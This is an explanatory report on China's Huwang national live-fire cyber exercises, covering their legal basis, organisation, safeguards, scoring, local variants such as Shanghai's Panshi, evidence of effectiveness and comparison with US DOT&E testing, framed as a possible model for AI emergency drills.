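# China's national live-fire cyber exercises as a model for AI emergency drills

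## What are China's national live-fire cyber exercises?

Once a year, China's Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police authority, authorises teams of security specialists to break into the working computer networks of government bodies and important companies while the networks' owners try to stop them. The exercise, first held in 2016, is called Huwang (护网, "protect the net"), which Chinese security workers often write as HVV. It mainly targets what Chinese law calls critical information infrastructure, meaning networks in fields such as energy, finance, transport and telecommunications whose failure would seriously harm security, the economy or the public.

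The exercises use real attacks on real systems, so they test how an organisation responds under attack as well as its plans. This makes them a possible model for artificial intelligence (AI) emergency drills. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) publishes little about them, and most of the public detail comes from security companies that supply attackers and defenders and earn more as the exercises grow.

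### Three ways to rehearse an emergency

In a tabletop exercise, officials and companies say what they would do as a scenario unfolds, without touching any systems. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation includes one in GridEx, the exercise it runs every two years for the power industry. More than 100 executives and staff from electricity companies, other industries and government joined the November 2019 session, according to *网络安全攻防演习全攻略* (2021), a guide to attack-defence exercises by QiAnXin, one of China's largest cybersecurity companies.

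A command exercise uses real command posts and communication lines to respond to a simulated event. Macau held one on 11 December 2020. Officials and infrastructure operators, including the water and electricity companies, responded to simulated cyber intrusions at many operators at once. For about three hours, they sent warnings and progress reports through the territory's incident-notification platform, which they would also use in a real crisis.

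In live-fire exercises, attackers use real techniques in real time, under agreed rules. Many take place on a cyber range, a replica network built for practice. *Downrange*, a survey of Chinese ranges by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes a yearly competition in Chengdu that imitates NATO's Locked Shields exercise and brings together military, company and infrastructure teams. Huwang attackers instead work on the networks that participants use every day. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *2022 White Paper on the Live-Fire Capabilities of Cybersecurity Talents* defines such drills as attacks that organisers can control and audit, "in a real network environment". The attackers try to gain full control of a specified system through administrator privileges, but they must not disrupt the business that runs on it.

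Using a working network matters because a replica has only the weaknesses its builders thought to copy. QiAnXin lists unmaintained old systems and forgotten internet-facing equipment among the common ways attackers get in, and few builders of a replica would think to include those.

Chinese accounts tend to present foreign exercises as forerunners of China's own. QiAnXin names the American Cyber Storm series, alongside Locked Shields, as a reference for China's early exercises, and describes it as a contest between attacking and defending groups. However, *Cyber Storm V*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, presents the series as a safe place to coordinate and to practise response plans. By that description, Cyber Storm is closer to a command exercise and resembles Huwang less than the Chinese accounts suggest.

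Chinese sources use team colours inconsistently, so "attackers" and "defenders" are safer terms. In Western usage, a red team attacks and a blue team defends. The Chinese army does the reverse, and a "blue force" plays the foreign enemy at its Zhurihe training base. Talbert (2026), in *Chinese Grid Operators Maintain Offensive Cyber Programs*, reports that government agencies and major companies follow the army's usage, while security blogs and everyday talk follow the Western one. The Chinese Ministry of Education white paper is an exception, putting "red team experts" on the attacking side. QiAnXin's handbook for organisers, *紫队视角下的实战攻防演习组织* (2019), also makes the attackers red because most practitioners do, but notes that there is no strict rule. It adds a purple team for the organisers.

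### From a few participants to more than a hundred

Stories that circulate in the Chinese security trade name the civil aviation authority and State Grid, the larger of China's two state-owned grid companies, as the ministry's partners in the first exercise. QiAnXin mentions only "a few" participating organisations in 2016 and names none of them. The story is plausible, but it remains hearsay. The dated record looks like this:

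| Year | What the source reports | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First national exercise, with a few participating organisations | Vendor (QiAnXin) |
| 2017 | Organisers begin to link exercises to security for major events | Vendor (QiAnXin) |
| 2018 | Exercises spread to individual sectors and localities | Vendor (QiAnXin) |
| 2019 | More than 100 organisations in the national exercise | Vendor (QiAnXin) |
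| 2020 | One company deploys over 3,000 specialists and helps defend more than half of participants | Vendor (QiAnXin) |
| 2022 | Exercise usually lasts two weeks; it covers more industries, organisations and systems each year | Ministry-steered white paper (Chinese Ministry of Education) |
| 2026 | National activities usually start in July or August | Foreign analyst, from industry sites (Talbert) |

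Every count in the table comes from a single vendor. The 2022 white paper supports the claim that the exercise has grown, but it doesn't give the number of participants. The paper is also less official than its title page suggests. Two universities and a security company, Integrity Technologies, led the drafting under the guidance of an education ministry committee, and the police, who run the exercise, did not write it.

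The 2020 figure is still useful because a company should know how many of its own people it sent. If about 3,000 specialists served a little over half of the participants, the whole exercise probably involved several thousand outside defenders, not counting the operators' own staff or the attackers.

The exercise's length is less clear. QiAnXin wrote in 2019 and again in 2021 that the annual exercise had been getting longer, but the white paper still gave two weeks as the norm in September 2022. Both could be right if the earliest exercises lasted only days, but neither source gives a length for each year. The timing has also varied. Talbert says the exercise usually starts in July or August, though geopolitical events sometimes shift the dates. In March 2021, QiAnXin announced that year's national exercise as imminent. The Communist Party's centenary that July may explain the early date.

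### A name shared with police campaigns

English-language accounts often confuse the exercise with police campaigns against online crime, partly because of how the ministry names them. Each year the MPS holds a work meeting for a programme named "Clean Net/Protect the Net" (净网/护网). Talbert describes this programme as a framework for national live-fire exercises, but that is true of only part of it.

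"Clean Net" is mainly a label for law enforcement. Police pursue hackers, traders in personal data and other online offenders, and they punish companies that break the rules. This work is far larger in scale than any exercise. In 2021 police investigated and resolved about 62,000 cybercrime cases, arrested 103,000 suspects and imposed administrative penalties on 27,000 internet companies and other bodies, according to ministry figures reported in *Public security department reviews cybercrime crackdown in 2021* (Yang, 2022). These figures do not measure how well anyone defended a network in an exercise.

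"Protect the Net" is the more ambiguous term, because it also covers routine supervision. At the 2025 meeting, the ministry told police to strengthen the protection of critical infrastructure and the "security testing of key systems". The same two Chinese characters may therefore describe both an inspector's check of a company's servers and an authorised attacker's attempt to break into them. The Huwang exercise itself is the contest between attackers and defenders.

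### The police, the internet regulator and the response team

Besides running the exercise, the MPS operates the multi-level protection system, which ranks networks by their sensitivity and the harm that damage to them could do, and sets tougher standards for higher ranks. Police also enforce the rules. According to the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice, police in Shanghai and three neighbouring provinces agreed in 2020 on common penalties for the 18 kinds of violation that the Cybersecurity Law, before its recent amendment, left to the police. The MPS can therefore fine the same operators it invites to defend themselves in Huwang, which must make the invitation hard to decline.

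The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, dates from 2014 and coordinates cybersecurity policy among the ministries. It has competed for authority with the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the police ministry. *Chinese Government Clarifies Cybersecurity Authorities* (2020), from DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, reports that the CAC was meant to oversee critical infrastructure protection together with sector regulators, but the MPS never fully handed over its powers. By 2020 the MPS had more authority than the CAC over infrastructure protection, while the CAC still ran security reviews of technology purchases.

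CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, monitors networks for threats and publishes yearly surveys of what it finds. Huanqiu's *数据显示中国遭受来自美国的网络攻击连续三年增加* (2021) reported that CNCERT captured more than 42 million samples of malicious software in 2020.

### The legal basis

Chinese law plainly obliges infrastructure operators to rehearse for emergencies. A duty to let police-authorised attackers into their networks is harder to find.

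The Cybersecurity Law, passed in November 2016 and in force since June 2017, sets out the basic drill duties. Legislators amended it in late 2025, adding two articles that changed the numbering of the relevant provisions. Article 36 (formerly 34) requires operators of critical information infrastructure to write incident response plans and practise them regularly. Article 41 (formerly 39) assigns the CAC to coordinate other departments so that operators hold regular emergency drills. Article 55 (formerly 53) requires regular drills of the national and sector-wide response plans.

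None of these articles mentions attacks on working networks, and a tabletop exercise could satisfy all of them. QiAnXin nonetheless dates the start of China's live-fire exercises to the law's passage. The timing fits only loosely, because the first exercise took place in 2016 and the law did not take effect until June 2017.

In 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, added the Regulations on the Security Protection of Critical Information Infrastructure. They require yearly security reviews, reports of breaches to government and dedicated security teams, according to Vumetric's *China orders annual security reviews for all critical information infrastructure operators* (2021). They also repeat the duty to hold drills. Article 31 matters most for the exercises. It forbids anyone to scan this infrastructure for vulnerabilities, or to run penetration tests (trial break-ins) against it, without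 approval from the CAC or the MPS or authorisation from the sector regulator or the operator. On a plain reading, MPS approval is enough, so a police-run exercise would not need the operator's consent.

The closest thing to a mandate for Huwang is a police document, the Chinese Ministry of Public Security's *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System*, which went to central government departments and centrally owned enterprises in July 2020. It requires operators of critical infrastructure and of networks ranked third-tier or higher to hold regular emergency drills and repair the weaknesses they discover. In a separate sentence, the ministry tells operators and sector regulators to cooperate with the inspections, contests and exercises that police organise every year. This separation suggests that the ministry sees its own exercises as distinct from an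 operator's emergency drills.

The same document requires organisations to pay for drills and competitions through their existing funding channels. It also requires police to assess each locality's cybersecurity work annually and report the results to Party committees and governments. These guiding opinions are administrative instructions, which rank below legislation, and they do not mention Huwang by name. Their lower legal rank probably matters little to a state-owned company, whose managers answer to the same Party and government.

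### Provincial, city, sector and company exercises

Huwang is the top level of a larger system of exercises. Police and cyberspace offices in provinces and cities arrange exercises for organisations in their areas. Regulators of finance, transport, health, education, power and telecommunications do the same within their sectors. Large companies and public institutions also test themselves. QiAnXin advises organisers to register each exercise with their superior bodies and with regulators such as the police, and to formally authorise the attackers before they begin.

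Most live-fire exercises take place below the national level. By August 2019 the company said it had experience from more than 200 of them, when China could have held at most four national ones. Between the start of 2018 and the middle of 2019, the company helped to organise 56 exercises for clients that included central ministries, provincial police, banks, energy companies, media organisations and the tobacco industry. It spent 1,463 person-days organising them, or about 26 per exercise, not counting the attackers' and defenders' time. Even so, a live-fire exercise can be small enough for a city government or a single company to hold.

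The two state-owned grid operators, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, now keep permanent teams of attackers and defenders, and China Southern sends its teams to national exercises. State Grid's teams reportedly found 1,323 vulnerabilities between January and May 2018. A China Southern subsidiary in Guangdong set aside roughly $175,000 of a cybersecurity purchase of about $6.5 million for technical support to improve its attack and defence skills, according to a 2024 procurement document that Talbert cites. Talbert argues that such teams could also serve Chinese operations abroad, but the spending alone is not enough evidence to establish this.

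Companies also run their own exercises to prepare for the national one. QiAnXin recommends that defenders rehearse internally before the official exercise starts, so they can find and fix system flaws and badly configured security equipment. According to the company, many large organisations now ask a security firm to attack their live networks, then plan their security purchases around what the attackers reach.

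## How does an exercise run, from choosing targets to scoring?

No rule book for the Huwang exercise appears to be public. The best guides to how it probably runs are two documents, one about exercises in general and one about local exercises. QiAnXin's 2019 handbook covers every stage of organising an exercise, but it is written from the standpoint of a company that sells help to organisers. The second document is a tender issued in May 2026 by the Pudong district branch of Shanghai's police (浦东分局) for a contractor to run two local exercises. The tender is official and carries financial penalties, but it covers only one district, and the police there call the activity "non-destructive penetration testing". The two documents agree on most points, so the national exercise probably follows a similar order.

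### Choosing targets and authorising the attack

Organisers choose which organisations to target and which of their systems. They select the systems themselves or ask participants to nominate some. They usually prefer critical information infrastructure, important business systems and public websites. QiAnXin advises them to pick systems that hold no state secrets. In Pudong, the police choose the targets and will give the contractor a list of at least 140 organisations.

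Once the organiser has formally authorised the attackers, the rules set their target but let them choose how to reach it. They may come in through a branch office, a forgotten website or a supplier. They must tell the command post about any weaknesses they attack along the way, and they must not damage anything along the way. Leaving the route open makes the exercise more realistic, but it also puts more people at risk. A supplier could be attacked without having agreed to take part, and the handbook has no procedure for obtaining its consent.

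### Recruiting attackers and preparing defenders

Security companies supply most of the attackers, usually as separate teams of three to five people. Organisers check each member's skills and background, and outside staff sign confidentiality agreements. The Pudong police want at least four teams of four for each exercise. Every member must have taken part in two earlier exercises, have successfully broken into a system and have no criminal record. Three referees, a project manager and two technicians bring the total to at least 22 people.

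The police will give the contractor at least two weeks' notice of each exercise. Within seven days, the contractor must submit a plan that names the teams and referees and includes the results of their background checks. It must finish preparing two days before the exercise starts.

Most defenders are the operators' own technical staff, working alongside hired specialists. Under QiAnXin's 2021 guide, they first list every device, program and internet connection, and who is responsible for each. They then disconnect whatever nobody needs. Some also set up decoy systems, which have no business use, so anyone who touches one is probably an intruder. Just before the exercise starts, defenders confirm that the target systems work and are backed up.

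Coordination seems to have been a weak point. QiAnXin repeats an old joke among defenders that they communicated by shouting and responded by hand. It recommends putting a senior leader in charge, writing down the response procedure and running everything through one command platform. The advice is sensible, but the same issue of the company's magazine also promotes nine QiAnXin products as "weapons" for the 2021 exercise.

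All this preparation means defenders know roughly when the attack will come, so the exercise tests an organisation when it is most alert.

### The live period

The Chinese Ministry of Education white paper gives two weeks as the length of the national exercise. QiAnXin recommends one to two weeks for exercises in general, and each Pudong exercise will last ten days. MaGe Linux Operations' *What Is China's "Huwang" Cybersecurity Exercise* gives two to three weeks for the national exercise, about two weeks for provincial ones and about one week for those within an industry. This account is less reliable because MaGe is a training firm advertising places in the exercise to its graduates, and the same article elsewhere gives the attackers a month.

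Organisers can run the contest during office hours or around the clock. QiAnXin treats the eight-hour working day as normal, and attackers must stop when the permitted hours end. The command post, attackers and defenders work in separate places. After a launch meeting of about half an hour, at which the attacking teams draw lots for their groups, the contest goes roughly like this:

1. Attackers survey what the organisation exposes to the internet and look for a way in. They may use flaws in software, weak passwords, messages that deceive staff, or a supplier's access.
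2. Once inside, they move through the internal network towards the target system.
3. Defenders watch for unusual activity, confirm which alarms are real, block the intruders and keep a record.
4. When attackers gain control of something, they save screenshots as proof and submit them through the exercise platform.
5. Experts check that the weakness is real, and referees award points.

Officials can follow all of this live. The Pudong police have specified large screens that show a map, attack traffic, team rankings, successful attacks and defences, and video from the room. If defenders cannot handle an emergency, QiAnXin has the organiser send its own response staff to help restore the system.

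### Safeguards for working systems

A careless attack on a working network could disrupt a hospital or a payment service. QiAnXin's rules therefore forbid attackers from paralysing a business, altering or leaking its information, or leaving hidden access behind. Attackers need special permission to flood a system with traffic until it fails. They may not bribe the defenders' staff, break into buildings, tap outside cables or jam radio signals, or use malicious software that destroys files, crashes servers or spreads by itself. The command post supplies the software they use to control the machines they have entered.

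These bans also limit what the exercise can test. A hostile state might bribe an employee or release a self-spreading program, and an operator could do well in the exercise without having faced either.

Organisers avoid part of the problem by replacing harmful acts with harmless substitutes. For example, attackers who gain control of a public website must ask the command post for permission before altering it. If it agrees, they post a picture it has supplied on a page it has chosen. The public sees at most an odd picture, but the defenders still have to notice the change, investigate it and restore the page, much as they would after a real attack.

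Organisers enforce the rules by supervising the attackers. They issue computers that record the attackers' screens, and analysts capture the attack traffic and compare it with each team's reports. Cameras cover the rooms, and staff check identities every day to stop teams from bringing in stronger substitutes. When the organisers spot a forbidden attack, they block it, have people deal with the consequences and issue a notice about the team responsible. QiAnXin allows some attackers to work off site, where cameras are presumably less useful. The Pudong police are stricter, requiring everyone involved to stay on site throughout and the contractor to record everything each team member does.

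The last protection during the live period is the stop order. If a system fails, its defenders take emergency measures and report to the command post, which tells the attackers to stop immediately. The order works because the attackers are few, known by name and within reach of the command post. But it takes effect only after someone notices and reports the damage, so the backups still matter.

Data needs protection too, because a successful exercise produces detailed records of how to break into important organisations. QiAnXin tells organisers to wipe the attackers' computers afterwards. The Pudong contractor must hand over its recordings and clear the stored data within a week of each exercise. All the data belongs to the police, and the contractor may not use it for anything else. These rules reduce the risk of a leak from the contractor, but they leave a single police branch holding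 details of the weaknesses of perhaps 140 organisations.

How closely the national exercise follows these practices is uncertain, because the details come from QiAnXin and one district.

### How referees award points

According to QiAnXin, attackers earn points for capturing the target system itself, systems that control many others, account information and other important systems. Referees also consider the damage an attack could have done, its accuracy, the time it took and the number of weaknesses the team found. Teams lose points for breaking the rules.

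A slide deck from a security conference in Changsha gives a more recent idea of what counts as valuable. Botcrawl's *Chinese Cyber Attack Training Exposes Government Network Weaknesses and Red Team Tactics*, a blog article about the slides, describes three tiers for exercises in the government sector:

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| High value | Access-control hubs, cloud management platforms, population databases, healthcare systems |
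| Medium value | The systems behind government mobile apps, official social media accounts, financial administration tools |
| Low value | Public websites, retired systems, badly isolated test systems |

The presenter used an alias, so the tiers may reflect one practitioner's experience more than an official rule. They do fit QiAnXin's older list, which also has a separate category for systems that control other systems.

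The Pudong tender provides the strongest evidence that a national points system exists. It requires at least 21 "A-class" reports from each exercise, defined as reports on targets that score more than 2,000 points under the "national adjudication standard". The police do not reproduce that standard, but the quota shows how much success they expect. Two exercises would yield at least 42 such reports, which is 30 per cent of the 140 organisations if 140 is the total for the year and no organisation counts twice.

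Defenders seem to start with a full score of 10,000 points and lose some for each breach, according to MaGe Linux Operations. Since 2021, it says, they have been able to reduce the loss by detecting the attack, responding and recovering, and they earn extra points only by finding real hackers. No official document confirms the figure of 10,000, but it is at least of the same order as Pudong's threshold of 2,000.

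QiAnXin's more generous 2019 scheme gave defenders points for discovering an attack, removing it, handling the emergency, tracing the attackers and writing a good final report, and it suggested extra points for counterattacks. In March 2021 the company still described tracing as an important source of bonus points. Both accounts could be accurate if the ministry tightened the rules for the exercise later that year, or if local organisers kept the bonus after the national exercise dropped it.

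Defenders use decoys and records of the attack to trace the attackers, and QiAnXin also discusses taking control of the attackers' machines. In one 2020 exercise, attackers set up their own decoys for the defenders who were tracing them, collected some passwords and broke in a second time.

Referees need to be independent to settle such contests, and those in Pudong may not be. One contractor, which is not allowed to subcontract the work, supplies both the attacking teams and the referees who mark them. It also loses 1 per cent of the contract price for each A-class report short of the required 21, which gives it a reason to mark generously. Recordings of the attacks provide some protection, as does the rule that referees must have worked on at least four large exercises. Participants can appeal, although the same referees hear the appeal. The police make the final decision.

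### An illustrative score

Suppose a city gas company takes part, with its billing system as the target. Every number in this example is invented except the starting score of 10,000.

Attackers earn 100 points for a staff account, 1,000 for the company's central login system and 3,000 for the billing system. The company loses the same number of points. It can then recover 20 per cent of the loss by detecting and reporting the intrusion, 30 per cent by removing the attackers and restoring its systems, and 10 per cent by tracing the attack to the team behind it.

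| What happens | Attackers gain | Company recovers | Company's final score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| It never notices the attack | 4,100 | 0 | 5,900 |
| It notices after losing the billing system, then does everything right | 4,100 | 2,460 | 8,360 |
| It notices at the login system, stops the attack and does everything right | 1,100 | 660 | 9,560 |

The company earns 2,460 points for a good response, even after the attackers have reached their target, and another 1,200 for noticing the attack earlier. The attackers score the same in the first two cases, because being caught doesn't lower their score unless it also stops them. If they crashed the billing system on the way, the referees would deduct points for breaking the rules.

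### Clean-up, repair and inspection

When the contest ends, attackers hand in their reports and the organisers check them against the recorded traffic to find anything left behind. The organisers remove hidden access, cancel the accounts that the attackers used or created, and close the attackers' network connections before compiling the results. They confirm which organisation owns each breached system, since attackers who take an open route can easily end up in someone else's network, and then settle the rankings. Attackers and defenders discuss their experiences at a closing meeting, where the best teams receive trophies and certificates.

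Each defender should then learn how the attackers got in and what to fix. The Pudong police require a separate report for every target organisation, covering the attackers' route, the weaknesses, how serious they are and the recommended repairs. The attackers must also help with the repairs. A summary of the whole exercise is due within a week.

Follow-up is the least documented stage. In QiAnXin's description, the organiser presses defenders to make repairs and report back on them, and the Pudong police list supervising repairs as one purpose of their exercises. Neither describes a second attack to check that a repair works, although a failed attempt to exploit the same problem would be stronger evidence than the operator's own statement that it has been fixed. Pudong's second exercise could test repairs if it returned to organisations from the first, but the tender does not require this.

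### Shanghai's Panshi exercise

Panshi (磐石, "bedrock") is a yearly exercise for Shanghai's telecommunications and internet industry. It is separate from the Huwang exercise and has a different leader, the Shanghai Communications Administration, which regulates telecommunications in the city. Its partners in 2022 included the police, the city's internet regulator, and the city's economic and information commission.

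That year, 30 attacking teams faced 123 companies in telecommunications, internet services, connected vehicles and industrial networks, according to DeWu Technology's *What Shanghai’s “Panshi Action” Cyber Drill Reveals About Industry Security*. Before the contest, the organisers refined the judging rules, selected the teams and defined the targets. Judges, attackers and defenders spoke at the closing conference. The organisers gave separate awards to attackers, defenders, judges and organisations that had improved, but DeWu reports no point values.

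The article comes from the technology account of a shopping app whose owner won an award as a defender. It dates the closing conference to 10 March 2022. The year should probably be 2023, because the article links the exercise to the national plan for a "Digital China", which Beijing did not publish until February 2023.

*How Xiaohongshu's Security Team Achieved Zero Defense Losses*, by Xiaohongshu Tech REDtech, describes the 2024 exercise from a defender's perspective. Xiaohongshu, a social media company, came first among the defenders. Its team monitored network traffic and system records across the whole platform, traced more than ten attackers and "neutralized several of them". The company calls the result a "zero defense loss". This may mean that defenders start with points and Xiaohongshu lost none, or only that none of its systems was breached. The article's emphasis on tracing attackers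 suggests that Panshi's organisers still valued tracing in 2024, whatever the national rules were by then.

Other local exercises show how much the balance between attackers and defenders varies:

| Exercise | Attacking teams | Defenders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panshi, 2022 | 30 | 123 companies | Participant (DeWu Technology) |
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei telecommunications exercise, 2024 | 16 | 29 teams | Participant (Tianyi Cloud) |
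| Pudong, planned from May 2026 | At least 4 per exercise | At least 140 organisations | Police tender |

The middle row comes from Tianyi Cloud (2024), a state-owned cloud company that won an award as an attacker. For each attacking team, Panshi had about four companies and the northern exercise had about two defending teams, while Pudong will have as many as 35 organisations. A team with two opponents can pursue each in depth. In Pudong, 16 attackers working for 20 days in all would have little more than two person-days for each organisation. That is enough time to find obvious weaknesses, but seldom enough for the kind of patient intrusion a foreign intelligence service might attempt. An operator could therefore conclude less about its security from a clean result in Pudong than from one in the northern exercise.

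### AI in recent exercises

Defenders have used machine learning for years. In 2021 QiAnXin was already promoting a tool that learns how a server normally behaves and raises an alarm when something changes, along with a traffic monitor it described as using AI. These products help people spot attacks, but they don't plan and carry out a series of actions on their own, as AI agents do.

AI tools for attackers were on the market by the end of 2024. That December, Shanghai's economic and information commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) included a platform for automated penetration testing with AI in its list of selected security products, *2024年上海市网络安全产业创新攻关成果目录* (2024). The commission had helped organise Panshi in 2022. The list gives only the names of products and their makers, so it doesn't show whether anyone used the platform in an exercise, though that would have been a natural place to try it.

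Slides described by Botcrawl give a figure of more than 46 government-sector exercises for 2025. None of the example targets in Botcrawl's article is an AI service. The 2026 Pudong tender mentions neither AI targets nor AI agents, and it describes attackers as people with work histories and background checks. But the police have not published their list of targets, and their requirements would not stop an attacker from using an AI agent on a recorded computer. The teams would have good reason to automate what they can, because they have two person-days for each organisation.

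There is no confirmed case of an AI service as a target, or of an AI agent on either side, in the 2025 or 2026 exercises, but the evidence is too thin to conclude that there were none. An AI service could also be a target without anyone labelling it as one. If a city runs a chatbot on its government cloud, attackers who take over the cloud management platform may also gain control of the chatbot, and the referees would record a breached cloud platform. Such an attack would test the security of the computers running the model, but not how the operator would cope if the model itself began to behave dangerously.

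## Do the exercises improve defence, and what are their costs?

Attacking a working network nearly always reveals weaknesses. It is less clear whether Chinese operators defend themselves any better for the rest of the year. The Ministry of Public Security may have an unpublished independent evaluation, but most public claims about results come from companies that sell services to the participants.

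### Signs of better defence

The most persuasive sign that the exercises improve defence is a change in how the attackers work, though the evidence is one vendor's recollection. According to QiAnXin, direct attacks from the internet usually succeeded in the first two years, and attackers who got past the outer defences moved around inside with little trouble. By 2018 defenders had become much better at noticing them, so attackers turned to stealthier methods, such as impersonating staff, setting up fake Wi-Fi networks and breaking in through suppliers. By 2020, QiAnXin reports, the older methods were working less and less often, so the teams looked for unknown flaws in business applications and security products. That takes more time and skill, and attackers would have little reason to do it if the easy methods still worked.

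The same guide also lists ten recurring weaknesses, many of them old. Attackers still got in through unrepaired flaws that had long been public, for example in WebLogic, a common program for running business applications. Some firewalls let every machine connect to every other, because staff had found no quicker way to keep services running. Some monitoring systems raised more than a thousand alarms a second, too many for anyone to pick out the real attack. Internal networks accounted for the largest share, 47 per cent, of the hidden dangers that QiAnXin counted in the 2020 exercises, and most of these were unrepaired flaws.

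Defence could be improving even though the old weaknesses persist, because the participants change. The national exercise grew quickly, and each newcomer brought its own neglected systems. QiAnXin credits the improvement to "some" organisations that had taken part before. If that is right, the exercise helps organisations that return, while the list of weaknesses also covers many first-time participants. Results for the same organisations over several years would show whether this explanation is correct.

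Some benefits may reach organisations that never take part, because when a manufacturer repairs a flaw found in an exercise, all its customers can install the repair. Attackers in the 2020 exercise found previously unknown flaws in several companies' security products. By October of that year CNVD, a national database of software flaws, had published 122 high-risk flaws in security products, more than in any earlier full year. QiAnXin doesn't say how many of them came from exercises.

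An exercise can also expose a real intruder. QiAnXin says that during a central ministry's exercise in 2020, defenders traced an attack to OceanLotus, a hacking group that security researchers link to Vietnam. The story appears in an advertisement for the product the defenders used, so it calls for some caution, but it is plausible because an organisation that watches its network unusually closely for two weeks may well notice somebody who was already there.

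Spending has grown too, though the exercises are only one possible cause. QiAnXin cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that China's cybersecurity market would grow by 16.8 per cent a year from 2020 to 2024. New laws, a new national five-year plan and a rising number of attacks also encouraged spending. The grid operators' purchases are more specific evidence. In 2023 State Grid's headquarters bought technical support for attackers and defenders as two separately budgeted services, and Talbert found similar purchases by both grid companies from 2020 to 2025. These repeated purchases suggest a lasting commitment, but they don't measure how well the companies would cope with an attack.

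Operators' own accounts add little evidence, because companies have little reason to publicise a poor result and those that publish tend to have done well. DeWu and Xiaohongshu, for example, both wrote about Shanghai's Panshi exercise after performing well in it.

### Why counting flaws does not measure readiness

State Grid's standing teams found 1,323 vulnerabilities between January and May 2018, almost nine a day, according to a June 2018 Chinese article cited by Talbert. The national exercise may have encouraged State Grid to build those teams, but the figure is not a result of the exercise itself.

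The total also does not show that the grid became safer. It could include one flaw that would let an intruder cut power to a city alongside hundreds of trivial ones, and it could count the same flaw once for every machine that has it. Talbert reports that the teams submitted some original discoveries to national databases and built more than ten security tools, but does not say how many flaws were repaired.

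The number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look. CNVD recorded 20,704 flaws in 2020, 28 per cent more than the year before. There was more software and more people were searching it, so the rise does not mean that Chinese software became 28 per cent worse. Likewise, a company that never looks for flaws will report none, while one that doubles its team of attackers may report twice as many even as it becomes safer.

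With the same amount of work, organisers could roughly estimate how many flaws the attackers missed by having two teams search the same network separately. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team has found 40 per cent of the first team's flaws. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 80 flaws are also 40 per cent of the total, which must then be about 200. The teams have found 140 between them, so about 60 remain. The estimate will usually be too low, since both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

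Even a complete list of an operator's flaws would not show how well it responds to an attack. An operator with many flaws may catch an intruder within minutes and restore its systems within an hour, while one with few may not notice for months. Better measures would include the time to detect an attack, the time to restore service, and the share of repairs that survive a second attack. An operator could compare these from year to year even if the attackers' methods changed.

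### What the Pentagon publishes about its own networks

The closest published counterpart comes from the US Defense Department. In fiscal year 2003, Congress directed the department's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to assess how military commands cope with cyberattacks during major exercises. Military teams attack working networks as a foreign adversary would, while the commands try to carry on with their missions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers more than 70 events in the year to September 2025, including smaller tests outside the exercises.

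The office keeps detailed results classified and gives them only to the people responsible for each network. But it publishes its general findings every year, so outsiders can see which problems persist.

| Report and fiscal year | Findings about defence | Findings about the tests |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E, 2016 | Attackers of moderate skill or less routinely broke in and stayed unnoticed for long periods | Commands seldom allowed fully realistic attacks |
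| DOT&E, 2022 | Well-trained defenders could do better by assuming that intruders were already inside | Too few people and resources to imitate state attackers well |
| DOT&E, 2023 | Fairly simple attacks using radio signals caused critical disruption | More realism in many commands, and a need for more attackers |
| DOT&E, 2025 | Attackers find it harder to get in and stay in, but gaps in incident reporting remain | Commands remain cautious about riskier injects |

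The finding that attackers now struggle to get in may mean that defence has improved, or that the attackers have fallen behind. An exercise measures defenders against the attackers available, so the defenders' score can rise when the attackers get weaker. DOT&E says in the same passage that the attackers need more resources. In 2016 it had already reported that demand for them had more than doubled while many of the best left for private companies.

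The 2016 report is old, but it contains the clearest evidence on how to make such tests useful. DOT&E described a "find-fix-verify" routine in which attackers find a weakness, the command repairs it with help, and independent testers check the repair. The office credited this routine with rapid improvements. It also found that most networks met the main security requirements but attackers kept getting in. A Chinese operator that passes an inspection under the multi-level protection system could likewise still be open to attack.

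Many of the recent findings concern people and organisations more than software. In 2025 the office found faults in how ships reported and classified incidents, how the services shared intelligence, and how commanders sent out specialist defence teams. To work on such problems, it helped the military's cyber defence command hold a wargame about decision-making. The command then revised its guides on the subject. The attacks on working networks had exposed a coordination problem, and working on it through discussion took fewer resources than further live attacks would have.

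The American tests also include entering buildings, which QiAnXin's rules forbid. DOT&E sponsored nine physical security assessments in 2025 and found weaknesses that exposed several sites to cyberattacks. In October 2024, its cyber programme took part in a naval event that paired AI-enabled attack tools with AI-enabled defences, to learn how to assess such systems.

DOT&E is an imperfect judge because it belongs to the department it assesses, asks for more attackers year after year, and has no comparison group of commands that skipped the tests. But it sells no security products, and it reports to Congress. China's police could publish equally general findings without naming any organisation or explaining how to break into one.

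### How the exercises distort behaviour

Operators want a good result, and some of what they do to get one has little lasting value.

Much of the problem comes from announcing the dates in advance. Defenders can postpone risky changes, cancel leave and watch their screens closely until the exercise ends. QiAnXin itself criticises last-minute preparation and says that organisations need to redesign their defences after an exercise. Some faults can't be fixed in a hurry. QiAnXin says that a large organisation with dozens of applications using thousands of network ports would struggle to write precise firewall rules for all of them quickly.

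Longer exercises help because few organisations can stay on high alert for months. The American evidence for them is strong. In 2016 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported that long-running attack teams had found serious weaknesses that more than ten years of short exercises had missed. By 2025 the office was running six such campaigns, some of which used access gained at one command to prepare attacks on another, as a real adversary would. The drawbacks are that longer exercises occupy skilled attackers for longer and give outsiders access to a working network for months.

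Unannounced exercises would be a more direct remedy. The law may allow them, because the MPS appears not to need the operator's consent. Safety is a harder problem, because if nobody at a hospital knew about the exercise, its staff might shut down a ward's computers to stop a harmless intruder, and the order to stop the attack could come too late to prevent this. A few trusted people at each operator would therefore have to know about the exercise and keep it secret.

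Temporary restrictions distort the results in a different way. Ctyun, the website of the state-owned provider Tianyi Cloud, recommends settings for customers to use during exercises. If a website normally receives no requests from outside mainland China, Ctyun suggests blocking all such requests for the duration. This has almost no effect on a purely domestic site, though a determined foreign attacker could get round it by using a computer inside China. Ctyun also recommends a stricter set of filters and warns that they may raise false alarms, so some genuine users may be blocked.

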